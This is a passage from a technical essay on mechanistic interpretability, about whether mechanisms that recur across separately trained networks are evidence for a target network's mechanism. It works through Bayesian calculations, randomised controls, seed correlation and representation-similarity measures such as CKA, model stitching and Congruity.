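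Other networks can still help if at least one of them distinguishes A from B. Suppose that both explanations fit eight of ten reference networks, and only A fits the remaining two. The criterion favours A because it recurs in all ten networks and B in only eight. But only the last two networks are evidence for A over B. With the uniform prior from the earlier calculation, two results out of two give A a probability of 3/4, rather than the 11/12 that ten out of ten would give. Even this assumes that the two networks are typical. If tests can identify A when it is present but can never rule it out in a network that uses B, every network that distinguishes the two will favour A, however common B is.

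To try to break the tie, researchers can look at narrower networks and networks trained on several gates, which had fewer explanations in the toy experiments. Differences in how networks generalise can also help. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) describes work in which researchers trained hundreds of small models and correlated their attention patterns with their behaviour on inputs unlike the training data. If reference networks that use A generalise differently from those that use B, the target's own behaviour on unusual inputs is evidence about which one it uses.

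### One method, one artefact

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain whose activity appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. The error came from running many statistical tests without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from this study and lists interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and causal abstraction, that give plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

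An artefact of this kind can look like recurrence. Suppose a test reports algorithm A in 95 per cent of networks that use A, but also in 90 per cent of networks that use B. A researcher applies it to ten reference networks which all share one algorithm, and it reports A nine times and B once. If the test's errors are independent from network to network, the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of these reports if the networks use A divided by their probability if they use B, is

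(0.95 / 0.90)⁹ × (0.05 / 0.10) ≈ 1.63 × 0.50 ≈ 0.81

Nine reports of A out of ten are therefore very slight evidence for B. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the probability of A falls from 0.5 to 0.45. Ten networks that use B would also produce nine reports of A on average. Ten reports of A out of ten would favour A by only 1.7 to 1, and reaching 20 to 1 would take 56 reports of A without an exception. If the test reported A in only 5 per cent of B-networks, the original nine reports and one exception would favour A by about 17 billion to 1.

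Mahale found that changing the settings of a circuit search can move the main computation from early to late layers, which suggests one way such an artefact might arise. When Mahale summarised each circuit's main layers and size in a short statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator, two defensible choices of settings produced different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. Two laboratories that each applied their own settings to ten networks might therefore get the same result on all ten, yet disagree with each other about whether the computation was in the early or late layers. This possibility is speculative, because Mahale studied only one network, and a given setting may not have the same effect on others.

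The remedy is to run the same method on networks that can't contain the mechanism, such as untrained networks or trained ones with their weights randomised. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this a statistical test by comparing the method's score on the trained network with its scores on many randomised copies. In one experiment, the researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a network's activations, to tell whether film reviews were positive. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. Someone who compared the sentiment probes only with guessing would have concluded that every layer of BERT represents sentiment, and would probably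 have reached the same conclusion about copies trained from other random seeds.

A randomised control is easy to run, but it shows only how often the method reports A when the network has no relevant mechanism. The likelihood ratio depends on how often the method reports A when the network uses B. To measure that, researchers need networks they know use B, such as ones they have wired by hand. Untrained networks can also make the method seem less accurate than it is. A few of those in the toy experiments happened to compute a logic gate, so an explanation of how they did it was not necessarily false.

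This argument is a good reason to distrust reports from an untested method, but not to study one network alone. A test that reports A in 90 per cent of B-networks would also mislead someone who used it only on the target network. They would be less likely to notice, because discovering that a method gives the same answer everywhere requires comparing networks. Using several methods with unrelated weaknesses would also help, since they are less likely to produce the same error.

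### Ten seeds are not always ten cases

Most reference networks come from a few training recipes, because changing a seed is much easier than designing a new recipe. Networks from one recipe share its quirks, so ten networks that differ only in seed provide less evidence about a network trained with another recipe than ten independent cases would.

Statisticians have a standard formula for this. Let *n* be the number of networks from one recipe and *r* the correlation between the results of any two of them, measured across the whole range of recipes. Their effective number is

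*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The effective number is the number of independent results whose average would be as precise as the average of the *n* correlated ones. With *n* = 10 and *r* = 0.5, it is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. Adding more seeds hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, which is 2 in this case.

| Correlation *r* | Effective number, 10 seeds | Effective number, 100 seeds | Upper limit |
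|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The size of *r* depends on how much recipes differ. Let *p* again be the share of a recipe's networks that use A. If *p* is the same for every recipe, *r* is 0. If each recipe always leads to A or always leads to B, *r* is 1, and a second seed adds nothing. If *p* is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across recipes, *r* is 1/3 and ten seeds count as 2.5. So when a recipe produces the same mechanism every time, its seeds look like strong evidence but provide the least information about other recipes.

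The discount does not apply when the target shares the reference networks' recipe. The researcher then wants to know *p* for that recipe, and each seed is a separate draw from it. The quirks that make the reference networks resemble one another also affect the target, so their correlation makes them informative about it. If *r* were 0, every recipe would have the same *p*, and someone who already knew that value would learn nothing about the target from other seeds. The researcher in the earlier calculation who was certain that each run was a toss of a fair coin was in this position.

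Trott points out that most models are released without versions trained from other random seeds. Researchers must then decide which other networks are similar enough to count. Trott adds that the available models are not a representative sample, because developers choose which ones to release for research or commercial reasons.

Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Any individual belongs to many classes, and a property can have a different frequency in each. Suppose A occurs in 9 of 10 networks with the target's architecture, but in only 3 of 10 networks trained on similar data. The target belongs to both classes, and the frequencies alone don't determine which to use. Narrowing the class to networks that share the target's architecture and were trained on similar data makes it more relevant but smaller. The narrowest class contains only the target, and the critics wanted to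 start with that class. The choice is especially difficult if someone suspects the target has a hidden behaviour that other networks lack.

Trott's experiments suggest that the right class depends on the property in question. Trott studied attention heads that focus on the immediately preceding token (a word or part of a word) in Pythia models of four sizes, with nine seeds each, and tracked how strongly the heads did this during training. The resulting curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. (These figures compare the shapes of learning curves and are not values of *r* in the formula.) The location of the heads was much less consistent, even among seeds of the smallest model, where they tended to appear in layer 3 in some and layer 4 in others. Models of all four sizes could therefore serve as one class when the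 question is when such heads form, but even a change of seed matters when the question is where they are.

This makes the reference-class problem partly empirical. A class is suitable if its members share whatever causes the mechanism, and researchers can look for those causes by changing one part of the recipe at a time. If the share of networks that use A stays the same when the size changes, networks of different sizes can go in the same class. A researcher who doesn't know the causes can at least use more recipes. At *r* = 0.5, two seeds from each of five recipes count as 6.7 independent cases, compared with 1.8 for ten seeds of one recipe. The 6.7 figure is too high if the recipes resemble one another, as they often do when developers copy architectures and use overlapping data.

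### When the target's own evidence runs out

The critics' advice works well when an experiment on the target can decide the matter, as in the example with two redundant nodes, but it is less helpful when the evidence from the target is unstable. In Mahale's study, circuits of the same size disagreed less often than randomly chosen ones, so the evidence had some value. But even among pairs that used the same measure of a circuit's quality, the most influential setting, the statements differed in 59.4 per cent of cases.

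*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers in this position report every explanation that fits rather than choose one. In the two-node example, before the deciding experiment, they would report that either node is sufficient and that the data fit both. This is the critics' most defensible alternative to the recurrence criterion because it claims no more than the target's evidence supports. However, explanations that agree on all the tests so far may make different predictions about new inputs, and someone who has to act on a prediction needs to know how likely each explanation is. For that case, the paper suggests starting with a Bayesian prior over the explanations, which may include information from related studies, and updating it with experiments on the target. Results from separately trained networks could be part of that prior.

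## The intermediate view that recurrence fixes a family of explanations

The intermediate view, between relying on other networks and ignoring them, is that recurrence narrows the candidates to a family of mechanisms that share an overall plan but differ in the details. Researchers then have to inspect the target network itself to find out which member of the family it uses. The standard example comes from *A Toy Model of Universality*, where every network ran the same algorithm but used its own selection of irreducible representations (basic ways of writing the elements of a group as matrices).

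The view fits weak universality, the hypothesis that networks share principles but the details are partly arbitrary. It also combines the two aims that Trott distinguishes, since it pairs a general law about the family with a description of the individual member.

### Inference at two levels

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) takes roughly this approach to indirect object identification in Pythia models. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should prefer "Mary". Earlier work on GPT-2 small had described a three-step process for this task. First, some attention heads detect the repeated name and pass this information to a second group, the S-inhibition heads. These then steer the name-mover heads towards the other name. Finally, the name-mover heads copy that name to the output.

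The team reconstructed the circuit in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, then tested each step in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They used path patching, which alters some heads and lets the change reach the output only along a chosen route. Each step's score was the effect of the heads in the plan divided by the effect of all the components that could have contributed. Most scores were above 50 per cent, and the final step's scores were above 70 per cent.

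The details varied. The larger models used duplicate-token heads, which are one way of detecting the repeated name, but the 160M model did not. One of its heads became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and stopped after about 30 billion, when other heads took over. Copy-suppression heads, which make repeated words less likely, worked against the right answer in GPT-2 small but helped the Pythia models. Tigges and colleagues could use the plan from GPT-2 small to decide what to look for, but not all of its details held in Pythia.

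The two levels can be written as one formula. Let *F* be the family, *m* one of its members, *R* the results from the reference networks and *T* the results of tests on the target. Then

P(*m* | *R*, *T*) ∝ P(*F* | *R*) × P(*m* | *F*) × P(*T* | *m*)

The reference networks affect the first factor, and the target's own tests affect the last. The strict form of the intermediate view fixes the middle factor by treating all members of the family as equally likely in advance.

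Suppose a family has four members, A₁ to A₄, and a test on the target gives a result that is twenty times as likely under A₁ as under any alternative, inside or outside the family. With the uniform prior used earlier, now applied to the share of networks that belong to the family, the probabilities are:

| Reference networks in the family | Probability that the target is in the family | Probability of A₁ before the test | Probability of A₁ after the test |
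|---|---|---|---|
| none examined | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.74 |
| 10 of 10 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.86 |
| 100 of 100 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.87 |

Reference networks can't raise the probability of A₁ above 1/4 without evidence from the target, however many of them belong to the family. They still make the test more conclusive because they leave fewer plausible alternatives.

The strict form discards information if some members of the family are more common than others. If nine of ten reference networks use A₁, that is evidence about which member a network uses as well as about the family, and the earlier calculation applies. The intermediate view is therefore most useful when the plan hardly varies between networks and the details vary a lot. Whether mechanisms follow this pattern depends partly on which of their properties one compares.

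### Five respects in which mechanisms can correspond

Trott lists five such properties in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. The approach comes from neurophysiologists, who classify cells by several criteria because individual brains differ.

| Respect | Mechanisms in two networks correspond if they |
|---|---|
| Function | do the same job, wherever they are |
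| Position | occupy the same layer, or the same relative depth |
| Development | appear after a similar amount of training |
| Relation to other parts | interact with other components in the same way |
| Configuration | occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations |

Trott regards only function as strictly necessary for calling two circuits the same. Agreement in the other respects makes the identification more credible, and a disagreement is informative if researchers can trace it to another difference between the networks. On the intermediate view, the respects on this list in which networks agree define a family, and researchers have to check the remaining ones in the target.

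### When and where previous-token heads form

Trott's study of previous-token heads tested two of the five respects, development and position. Trott deliberately chose these heads as an easy case, because if researchers can't generalise about such a simple mechanism across very similar networks, they have little hope of doing so for complex ones. The nine seeds for each model size (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters) came from *PolyPythias*, by van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), and differ in their starting weights and the make-up of their training batches.

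The 36 networks processed ten English stories of about 1,000 words each, at 16 points in training. For a sentence of *n* tokens, a head's score was

(1/(*n* − 1)) × Σ *A*(*i*, *i* − 1)

where *A*(*i*, *j*) is the share of its attention that the head directs from token *i* to token *j*, and the sum runs from the second token to the last. A head that always attended only to the previous token would score 1.

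The highest score in each network rose sharply at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. A single smooth curve fitted to all four sizes explained 95 per cent of the variance and put the onset between 512 and 2,000 steps. Much of that variance is the rise itself, which all the networks share, so 95 per cent is easier to reach than it sounds. The scores also differed systematically, rising earlier, more steeply and to a higher peak in larger models.

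The heads' positions agreed much less. Across the four sizes, Trott found only some evidence of a peak in the middle layers. A different measure, which compared a token's attention to the previous token with its attention to itself, gave the same results for timing but not for position.

Limited agreement can still be useful. The 14M model has 24 heads, four in each of six layers. Someone who knows that the strongest previous-token head forms in layer 3 or 4 needs to examine only eight heads, and can identify the right one from the target's own attention patterns.

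Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, found a similar mixture when they compared all the attention heads in GPT-like models. Most heads had their closest match at a similar depth in networks trained from other seeds, but middle-layer heads more often matched heads in neighbouring layers. In deeper layers, the heads that were hardest to match tended to influence the model more than others in the same layer. A researcher who knew only what the networks had in common could therefore miss some of the most important parts of the target.

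As Trott acknowledges, attention patterns alone do not establish function. A head may attend to the previous token without the model using that information. Two heads can also have the same pattern for different reasons. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) tested Pythia-14M on ambiguous words whose meaning depends on the word before, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". Two heads in layer 3 attended strongly from "lamb" to the preceding word. When the phrase became "friendly sort of lamb", one head still attended to "friendly", but the other attended mostly to "of".

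Rivière and Trott then disabled both heads by zeroing the weights that direct their attention. They measured performance by how well the model's internal representations predicted people's judgments of whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Averaged over training, the model kept about 21 percentage points less of its original performance than when they disabled two other heads in the same layer. This is evidence of the heads' function in one network. They also examined attention patterns in nine more seeds, where the most attentive head was in layer 3 in about half and in layer 4 in the rest, but they did not repeat the ablations there. Such heads therefore form at similar points in training across seeds, but it has not yet been shown that they do the same job in each.

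### Families that are too wide

A critic may object that almost any result counts as recurrence if the family is wide enough. For example, "uses attention to pick out a name" would describe nearly every language model that can do the task, so we would learn very little about the target by placing it in that family.

Loose definitions can also group the wrong circuits. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measures the overlap of two circuits as the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in either. Circuits that one search method found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, while circuits that two methods found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23. A family defined by an overlap of at least 0.5 would typically include circuits for different tasks and exclude the circuit that a second method finds for the same task.

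Widening the search also makes recurrence easier to find. Bali and colleagues scored each head by its similarity to the best match in every other network. In one eight-layer model, the average score was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. When they allowed matches from any layer instead of only the same one, the scores rose slightly because there were more heads to choose from. A best match always exists, so it is evidence of a shared mechanism only if it is closer than unrelated heads would be.

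Defenders can reply that the wider a family is, the less its recurrence supports any one member, as the formula shows. If the family in the earlier example had forty members instead of four, finding it in all ten reference networks would leave A₁ with a probability of only 0.02. The same test on the target would raise this to 0.32, compared with 0.86 for the smaller family. Researchers who widen a family to make it recur more often gain confidence in a weaker claim. This reply works only if they define the family before they look at the target and know roughly how many distinct mechanisms it contains. For language models, they rarely know this number.

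### Networks that fit no known family

A network may also use a mechanism that nobody has found in any other. Studying reference networks makes this less likely but can't rule it out, and they are a poor guide to a network being audited because it behaves oddly.

Van der Wal and colleagues examined fifty training runs, ten at each of five model sizes. Two runs of the 410M model had final accuracies far from those of the others, and both also had sudden jumps in training error. The team summarised each run as a sequence of states, based on statistics of its weights. The stable runs passed through the states in order, but these two left the usual sequence long before their accuracy fell.

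One can therefore notice that a network is unusual without knowing its mechanism. But van der Wal and colleagues did not examine the circuits of the two outliers, so these networks may still have used familiar mechanisms for many tasks. A network with an ordinary training history may also have an unfamiliar mechanism, just as the Pythia-14M seeds developed along similar lines whether the key heads were in layer 3 or layer 4.

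A better safeguard is to include "none of the above" among the candidates. If the best-fitting member of the family accounts for little of the target's behaviour, the researcher should conclude that the target is outside the family, whatever the reference networks contain. Researchers can use the path-patching scores of Tigges and colleagues for this check. If the name-mover and copy-suppression heads had accounted for 10 per cent of the relevant effect in one model, instead of more than 70, something else would have produced most of that effect.

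The 160M model that lacked duplicate-token heads could count as a variant of the shared plan or as an exception to it. Treating it as a variant seems reasonable, because its induction heads also detect repetition. But if we avoid this conclusion by enlarging the family until the target fits, making every missing step optional after the fact, no network will ever fall outside the family. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks, which allow a greater variety of algorithms, may not show the same similarity.

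### What an informative family predicts

A family of explanations is informative only if it makes a prediction about a network nobody has yet inspected, and that prediction would probably fail for a network outside the family. Trott's results support the prediction that a new seed of Pythia-14M will develop a strong previous-token head by about step 2,000, most likely in layer 3 or 4. A seed with no such head by the end of training would count against the family, and a seed with the head in layer 6 would count against the predicted position.

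A description of the family should also specify what varies between its members and which experiment on the target would distinguish them. Otherwise, the second level of the inference cannot be carried out. If two members pass every test on the target, the intermediate view gives no reason to prefer either, and a researcher can report only the family. That is enough for some purposes, such as predicting a model's answers, which may require only the algorithm. It is not enough for disabling a behaviour, which requires knowing which heads produce it.

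Trott argues that families are useful even though researchers have to inspect the target anyway, because they need a vocabulary for describing how networks resemble one another and how they differ. They would need this even if software could find circuits automatically. Trott proposes developing a typology, comparable to a family tree of species, that predicts which pairs of networks will share a mechanism and in which respects.

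## Judging whether two networks implement the same mechanism

Deciding whether a reference network has the target's mechanism, or belongs to its family, requires a standard of sameness. Computer scientists have looked for such a standard for ordinary programs. In *When are two algorithms the same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue that no equivalence relation can capture when two programs express the same algorithm, because the intuitive notion of "the same algorithm" is not definite enough. They are arguing against the natural proposal to define an algorithm as a class of equivalent programs, which would allow programs in two different languages to express one algorithm and two programs that compute the same function to express different ones.

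*Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* treats the choice of relation as subjective but places every candidate between two extremes. At one extreme, no two programs are the same. At the other, all programs that compute the same function are the same, so quicksort and mergesort would count as one algorithm because both sort lists.

The recurrence criterion is useless if the standard for "same mechanism" is too strict or too loose. If two networks must have identical weights, nothing recurs, and if they only need to give identical answers, every explanation recurs in every network that can do the task. Between these extremes, the result depends on the standard. Suppose a target network builds XOR from "A OR B" and "NOT (A AND B)", and six of ten reference networks that compute XOR do the same. The mechanism recurs in all ten if we compare only answers, in six if we compare gates, and perhaps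 in one or two if we also require similar weights.

Shi and colleagues define one criterion as stronger than another if the weaker one accepts every pair of models that the stronger one accepts. Replacing a criterion with a weaker one can therefore never reduce recurrence. But not all criteria can be ranked this way. For example, two models may agree on each input's nearest neighbours but not on the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, or the reverse.

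To use the recurrence criterion, researchers need a standard that separates the explanations they are choosing between and ignores irrelevant differences, such as the order of the neurons. They don't need a universal definition of an algorithm. They should also compare each reference network directly with the target. Most tests accept small differences, which can add up, so network X may match Y and Y may match Z even though X does not match Z.

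### Similarity of representations

The most permissive tests compare two networks' activations on the same inputs. A popular measure is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). For *m* inputs, let *K* be the *m* × *m* table whose entry for inputs *i* and *j* is the dot product of a network's activations on them. Centring the table, so that every row and column has a mean of zero, gives *K̄*. For networks 1 and 2,

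CKA = ⟨*K̄*₁, *K̄*₂⟩ / (‖*K̄*₁‖ × ‖*K̄*₂‖)

The numerator multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up the products. Each norm in the denominator is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The result is 1 if the tables are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. Because each table compares inputs with inputs, the two networks' neurons do not have to correspond.

Canonical correlation analysis finds a weighted sum of one network's neurons and a weighted sum of the other's that correlate most strongly across the inputs. Their correlation is the first canonical correlation. The analysis then repeats the search among weighted sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and researchers often report the average of the canonical correlations. Stretching the activations in some direction changes CKA but not the canonical correlations, which count low-variance directions as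 much as high-variance ones.

Both measures can mislead, as the XOR networks show. Let network 1 have one neuron for "A OR B" and one for "NOT (A AND B)", and network 2 one for "A AND NOT B" and one for "B AND NOT A". We can also add a spare neuron that holds ten times the value of A and has no effect on later layers. Over the four possible inputs, the measures give:

| Networks compared | Linear CKA | Canonical correlations |
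|---|---|---|
| Different gates | 0.20 | 1, 0 |
| Different gates, both with the spare neuron | 0.9999 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Same gates, only one with the spare neuron | 0.46 | 1, 1 |

The first row has a perfect correlation because the two neurons in network 2 add up to XOR, and those in network 1 add up to XOR plus one. Networks that compute the same answer must represent it somewhere, so a high leading correlation may reflect only the shared task. In the second row, CKA is almost 1 because the strong but irrelevant spare neuron dominates both tables. The canonical correlations are all 1 because, with three independent neurons and only four inputs, a linear map plus a constant can turn any set of activations into any other. A meaningful comparison needs many more inputs than dimensions.

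Gröger and colleagues' correction, which uses randomly paired inputs, can remove chance agreement. Let *s* be the observed score, *c* a high percentile of the scores after shuffling one network's inputs, and *s*ₘₐₓ the highest possible score. The corrected score is (*s* − *c*)/(*s*ₘₐₓ − *c*), or zero if *s* is below *c*. For example, a CKA of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if *c* is 0.5. This correction would not remove the effect of the spare neuron, because both networks do represent A.

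The choice of similarity measure also affects which training methods seem to produce similar networks. Shi and colleagues analysed a simplified model of contrastive learning, in which a network learns to give related inputs similar representations and unrelated inputs different ones. They proved that, with enough data, two learners trained with different objectives rank the distances between inputs in the same order, although the distances themselves differ. A test that compares only the order would therefore find recurrence where a test that compares the distances would not. Several of the theory's predictions failed in trained networks that did not meet its assumptions, so the result is an example rather than a general law.

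### Model stitching

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations. Researchers run the early layers of network 1, pass the activations through a small map, usually linear, and feed the result into the later layers of network 2. They train only the map. If the combined network performs about as well as network 2, the early layers of network 1 supply what the later layers of network 2 need.

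Stitching is more demanding than comparing activations because the later layers must be able to use the information. The spare neuron doesn't affect the result, since the later layers don't depend on it. But the trained map can do part of the computation itself. In the XOR example, the map can add network 1's two neurons, subtract one, and send the result to network 2's first neuron while setting the second to zero. Network 2 combines its neurons with OR, so it outputs the right answer for every input, even though the two networks use different gates.

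In this case, we can detect the problem by comparing the translated activations with network 2's own. When A is 0 and B is 1, network 2's neurons should have the values 0 and 1, but the map supplies 1 and 0. Good performance after stitching therefore shows that the later layers can get the right answer from the translated activations, but not that the two networks reach that point by the same steps.

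### Alignment with a shared algorithm

Interchange interventions can test the intermediate steps. If two networks both pass with the same candidate algorithm, they count as implementing it.

This requires a candidate algorithm, which may be hard to write down for a complex task. Both networks may also align with a rival algorithm, as the XOR network of Méloux and colleagues did.

Another problem is how much freedom to allow in the map between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under mild assumptions, if the map can be any function, almost any network can be aligned with any algorithm for its task, which makes alignment trivial. Sun and Toneva discuss this result in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026).

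For example, suppose a layer has a different activation pattern for each of the four XOR inputs, and later layers turn each pattern into the right answer. An unrestricted map can work like a lookup table. For the first explanation, the table translates each pattern into values for "A OR B" and "NOT (A AND B)". An interchange intervention changes one of these values, and the table translates the new pair back into a pattern that gives the output the algorithm predicts. If no input produces the new pair, the table can assign it any pattern that gives this output. A different table does the same for "A AND NOT B" and "B AND NOT A". The network passes both tests, but the tables compute the gates.

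Researchers can prevent this by allowing only simple maps, such as linear ones. They then assume that networks store variables linearly, so they may miss an algorithm that encodes its variables in a more complicated way.

Sun and Toneva prove a related result about comparing two networks directly. If two networks give the same answers and researchers may choose any level of detail, the networks always count as equivalent. This can happen in several ways:

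- Researchers can describe each network only by its inputs and outputs, which makes the two descriptions identical.
- They can construct a third network that runs the two side by side and averages their answers. Each of the original networks is then a valid simplified description of the third.
- If each network has a component that affects nothing, an unrestricted map can pack the whole internal state of one network into the unused component of the other.

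Researchers therefore have to fix the level of detail before they compare networks, and they can also choose a level that is too fine. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* studies a simple copying task, in which a Pythia model sees a sequence of tokens and must continue it when the sequence starts again. The team searched for circuits using tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and from a mixture of them. Running three searches for each of these five conditions in each of five models gave 75 circuits. Circuits from different bands had different connections, but the connections found for one band also improved performance on the others. A core shared by most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance, and interchange interventions confirmed that internal states could be swapped between bands. If every difference in connections counted as a difference in mechanism,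 even two circuits from the same network could fail to match.

Some researchers instead compare smaller parts of the networks. They match attention heads by their attention patterns, or match features from learned dictionaries after applying a rotation. They also have to decide how close a match must be.

### Comparing sets of implementations

Sun and Toneva propose a test that does not require a candidate algorithm. In their terms, a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm correctly describes it at a chosen level of detail, and two algorithms are equivalent if they have the same implementations. This definition handles differences in notation well. For example, two XOR formulas related by De Morgan's laws would be equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other.

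Nobody can list all the implementations of an algorithm, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence with a score they call Congruity:

1. For each of the two networks, create variants by changing components that do not affect its behaviour on the task. These variants should still use the same algorithm.
2. Measure the distance between two variants by how badly a linear map predicts one's activations from the other's, in whichever direction is worse.
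3. Draw two variants of network 1 and one of network 2. Let *p*₁ be the probability that the first variant of network 1 is closer to the other variant of network 1 than to the variant of network 2. Define *p*₂ in the same way with the networks' roles reversed.
4. Calculate 1 − |*p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1|.

If the variants of both networks come from the same population, each comparison is equally likely to go either way, so both probabilities are 1/2 and the score is 1. If the variants form two separate clusters, both probabilities are 1 and the score is 0.

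To calibrate the score, Sun and Toneva used a task in which a transformer receives ten numbers between 1 and 10 and decides whether they are a permutation, meaning that every number appears exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it by hand. Four sort the list and then apply different checks, such as whether neighbouring numbers all differ by the same amount or whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates without sorting. One replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list and checks whether any two counts are equal.

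Researchers compiled six algorithms, four of them for sorting, into transformers and trained 100 variants of each, with two to six layers and widths from 32 to 2,048. All 600 networks were at least 96 per cent accurate. Similarity scores were high between variants of the same algorithm. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the sorting algorithms and the other two.

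The intermediate score makes sense because the four sorting algorithms share a step. The standard for a match affects recurrence, because the algorithms will mostly count as one mechanism if a score of 0.4 is enough, but as four if the score has to be close to 1.

This calibration is easier than the problem researchers usually face because the variants were trained to match the compiled network under interchange interventions. Their internal states may therefore be more alike than those of networks that learned the same algorithm independently. The scale also may not apply to other tasks. Sun and Toneva compared two tasks within GPT-2, predicting the next token in ordinary text and naming a word's part of speech. The score was 0.48, slightly higher than the score between two sorting algorithms.

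The formula can also score two networks as equivalent when their sets of variants do not overlap. Suppose the variants of network 1 are nearly identical, and those of network 2 are spread out around them. A variant of network 1 is then always closer to other variants of network 1 than to those of network 2, so *p*₁ is 1. A variant of network 2 may always be closer to the variants of network 1 than to other variants of network 2, so *p*₂ is 0. The score is then 1, the same as for equivalent networks. Reporting the two probabilities separately would be safer.

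Sun and Toneva also prove bounds that relate similar representations to similar algorithms. Let *d* be the distance between two networks' representations and *D* the distance between the sets of implementations of their algorithms. Leaving out terms for various errors, the bounds are

*d*/(*L* + 1) ≤ *D* ≤ *d* + *κ*₁ + *κ*₂

*L* limits how strongly a change in the circuit can affect the representations. Each *κ* is the greatest distance between two implementations of the same algorithm. The left-hand bound implies that very different representations are evidence of different algorithms. Similar representations are good evidence of similar algorithms only if *κ*₁ and *κ*₂ are small, because of the right-hand bound. A vague description, such as "finds the right name somehow", has many dissimilar implementations and therefore a large *κ*, so similar representations are weak evidence about whether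 the description is right.

The team then applied Congruity to indirect object identification in GPT-2 and Pythia models with between 85 million and 2.9 billion parameters. They made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of attention heads outside the known circuit with the outputs those heads produce when the names in the sentence are swapped. On 200 sentences, scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, and 0.13 between them.

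Sun and Toneva think this agrees with earlier circuit studies, which they read as finding one circuit in GPT-2 and a different one in Pythia. But models in the same family share much of their training recipe, which could make their representations similar even if their algorithms differ. Sun and Toneva also could not explain two exceptions, the unusually high scores of Pythia-160M with GPT-2 medium and of Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small. A better test would compare models from the same family that use different algorithms, or models from different families that use the same one.

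### Extracting and testing a core

Schiffman uses a method called Algorithmic Core Extraction to look for a part of each network's activations that is small enough to compare and that the task depends on. The method searches for directions that are both active, meaning the activations vary along them from input to input, and relevant, meaning a small change along them alters the output.

Let each row of a matrix *H* hold the activations for one input, minus their mean, and let each row of *J* hold the sensitivities of an output to those activations. A singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into patterns ordered by strength, gives

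*H J*ᵀ = *U Σ V*ᵀ

The core is the subspace spanned by the columns of *H*ᵀ*U*ᵣ, where *U*ᵣ contains the *r* strongest patterns. Schiffman then tests the core by ablation. A core is sufficient if the network still performs the task with only the core's activity, and necessary if removing that activity reduces performance to about chance.

### Networks trained on a Markov chain

In the simplest experiment, three one-layer transformers learned to predict a sequence made up of four different symbols. At each step, the sequence repeated its current symbol with probability 3/4 or moved to the next one with probability 1/4. This is a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each network had a 64-dimensional hidden state and a three-dimensional core. The full networks and the cores alone both reached an accuracy of 0.748, close to the maximum possible 0.75.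 Without the core, accuracy was between 0.24 and 0.26, near the chance level of 0.25.

The cores of different networks were almost at right angles, with angles between 76° and 89°. Schiffman nevertheless describes their average canonical correlation as near 0.99, though the individual values average between 0.975 and 0.985. The large angles are not very surprising, because nothing required the networks to use the same coordinates. On a scale where identical subspaces score 1, two random three-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space have an average overlap of 3/64, or about 0.05, and the cores overlapped by about 0.03.

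The high correlation also needs a control, which Schiffman provides with twelve networks. The first two canonical correlations were already 0.89 and 0.65 between random three-dimensional subspaces of different networks, and 0.90 and 0.79 between cores extracted from untrained networks. Only the third correlation clearly distinguished the trained cores, at 0.95, compared with 0.16 for random subspaces and 0.45 for cores from untrained networks.

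Schiffman also compared how the cores' states change over time by fitting a matrix to each core that predicts its next state from its current one. The matrix's eigenvalues describe how states grow, shrink or rotate, and they don't depend on the choice of coordinates. Apart from the eigenvalue 1, which every Markov chain has, the Markov chain's eigenvalues are 0.75 ± 0.25*i* and 0.50. All three cores had the complex pair, and their remaining eigenvalues were 0.51, 0.49 and 0.48.

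This is strong evidence that the cores carry the same information, but weaker evidence that the networks compute it in the same way. Suppose a core only represents each of the four symbols by a different point, with the points not all in one plane. A linear map plus a constant can turn any such set of four points into any other, so two such cores would have perfect canonical correlations. Each would also have the chain's eigenvalues, because the sequence determines how often one point follows another. Networks could therefore pass both comparisons even if they computed the four points differently.

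### Shared rotations with different frequencies

Schiffman also trained three two-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 53, where the count returns to 0 after 52. In each network's core, adding 1 to the answer corresponded to a set of rotations. Each rotation can be any whole multiple of 1/53 of a circle, which allows 26 frequencies if we ignore direction. The three networks used different sets of these frequencies.

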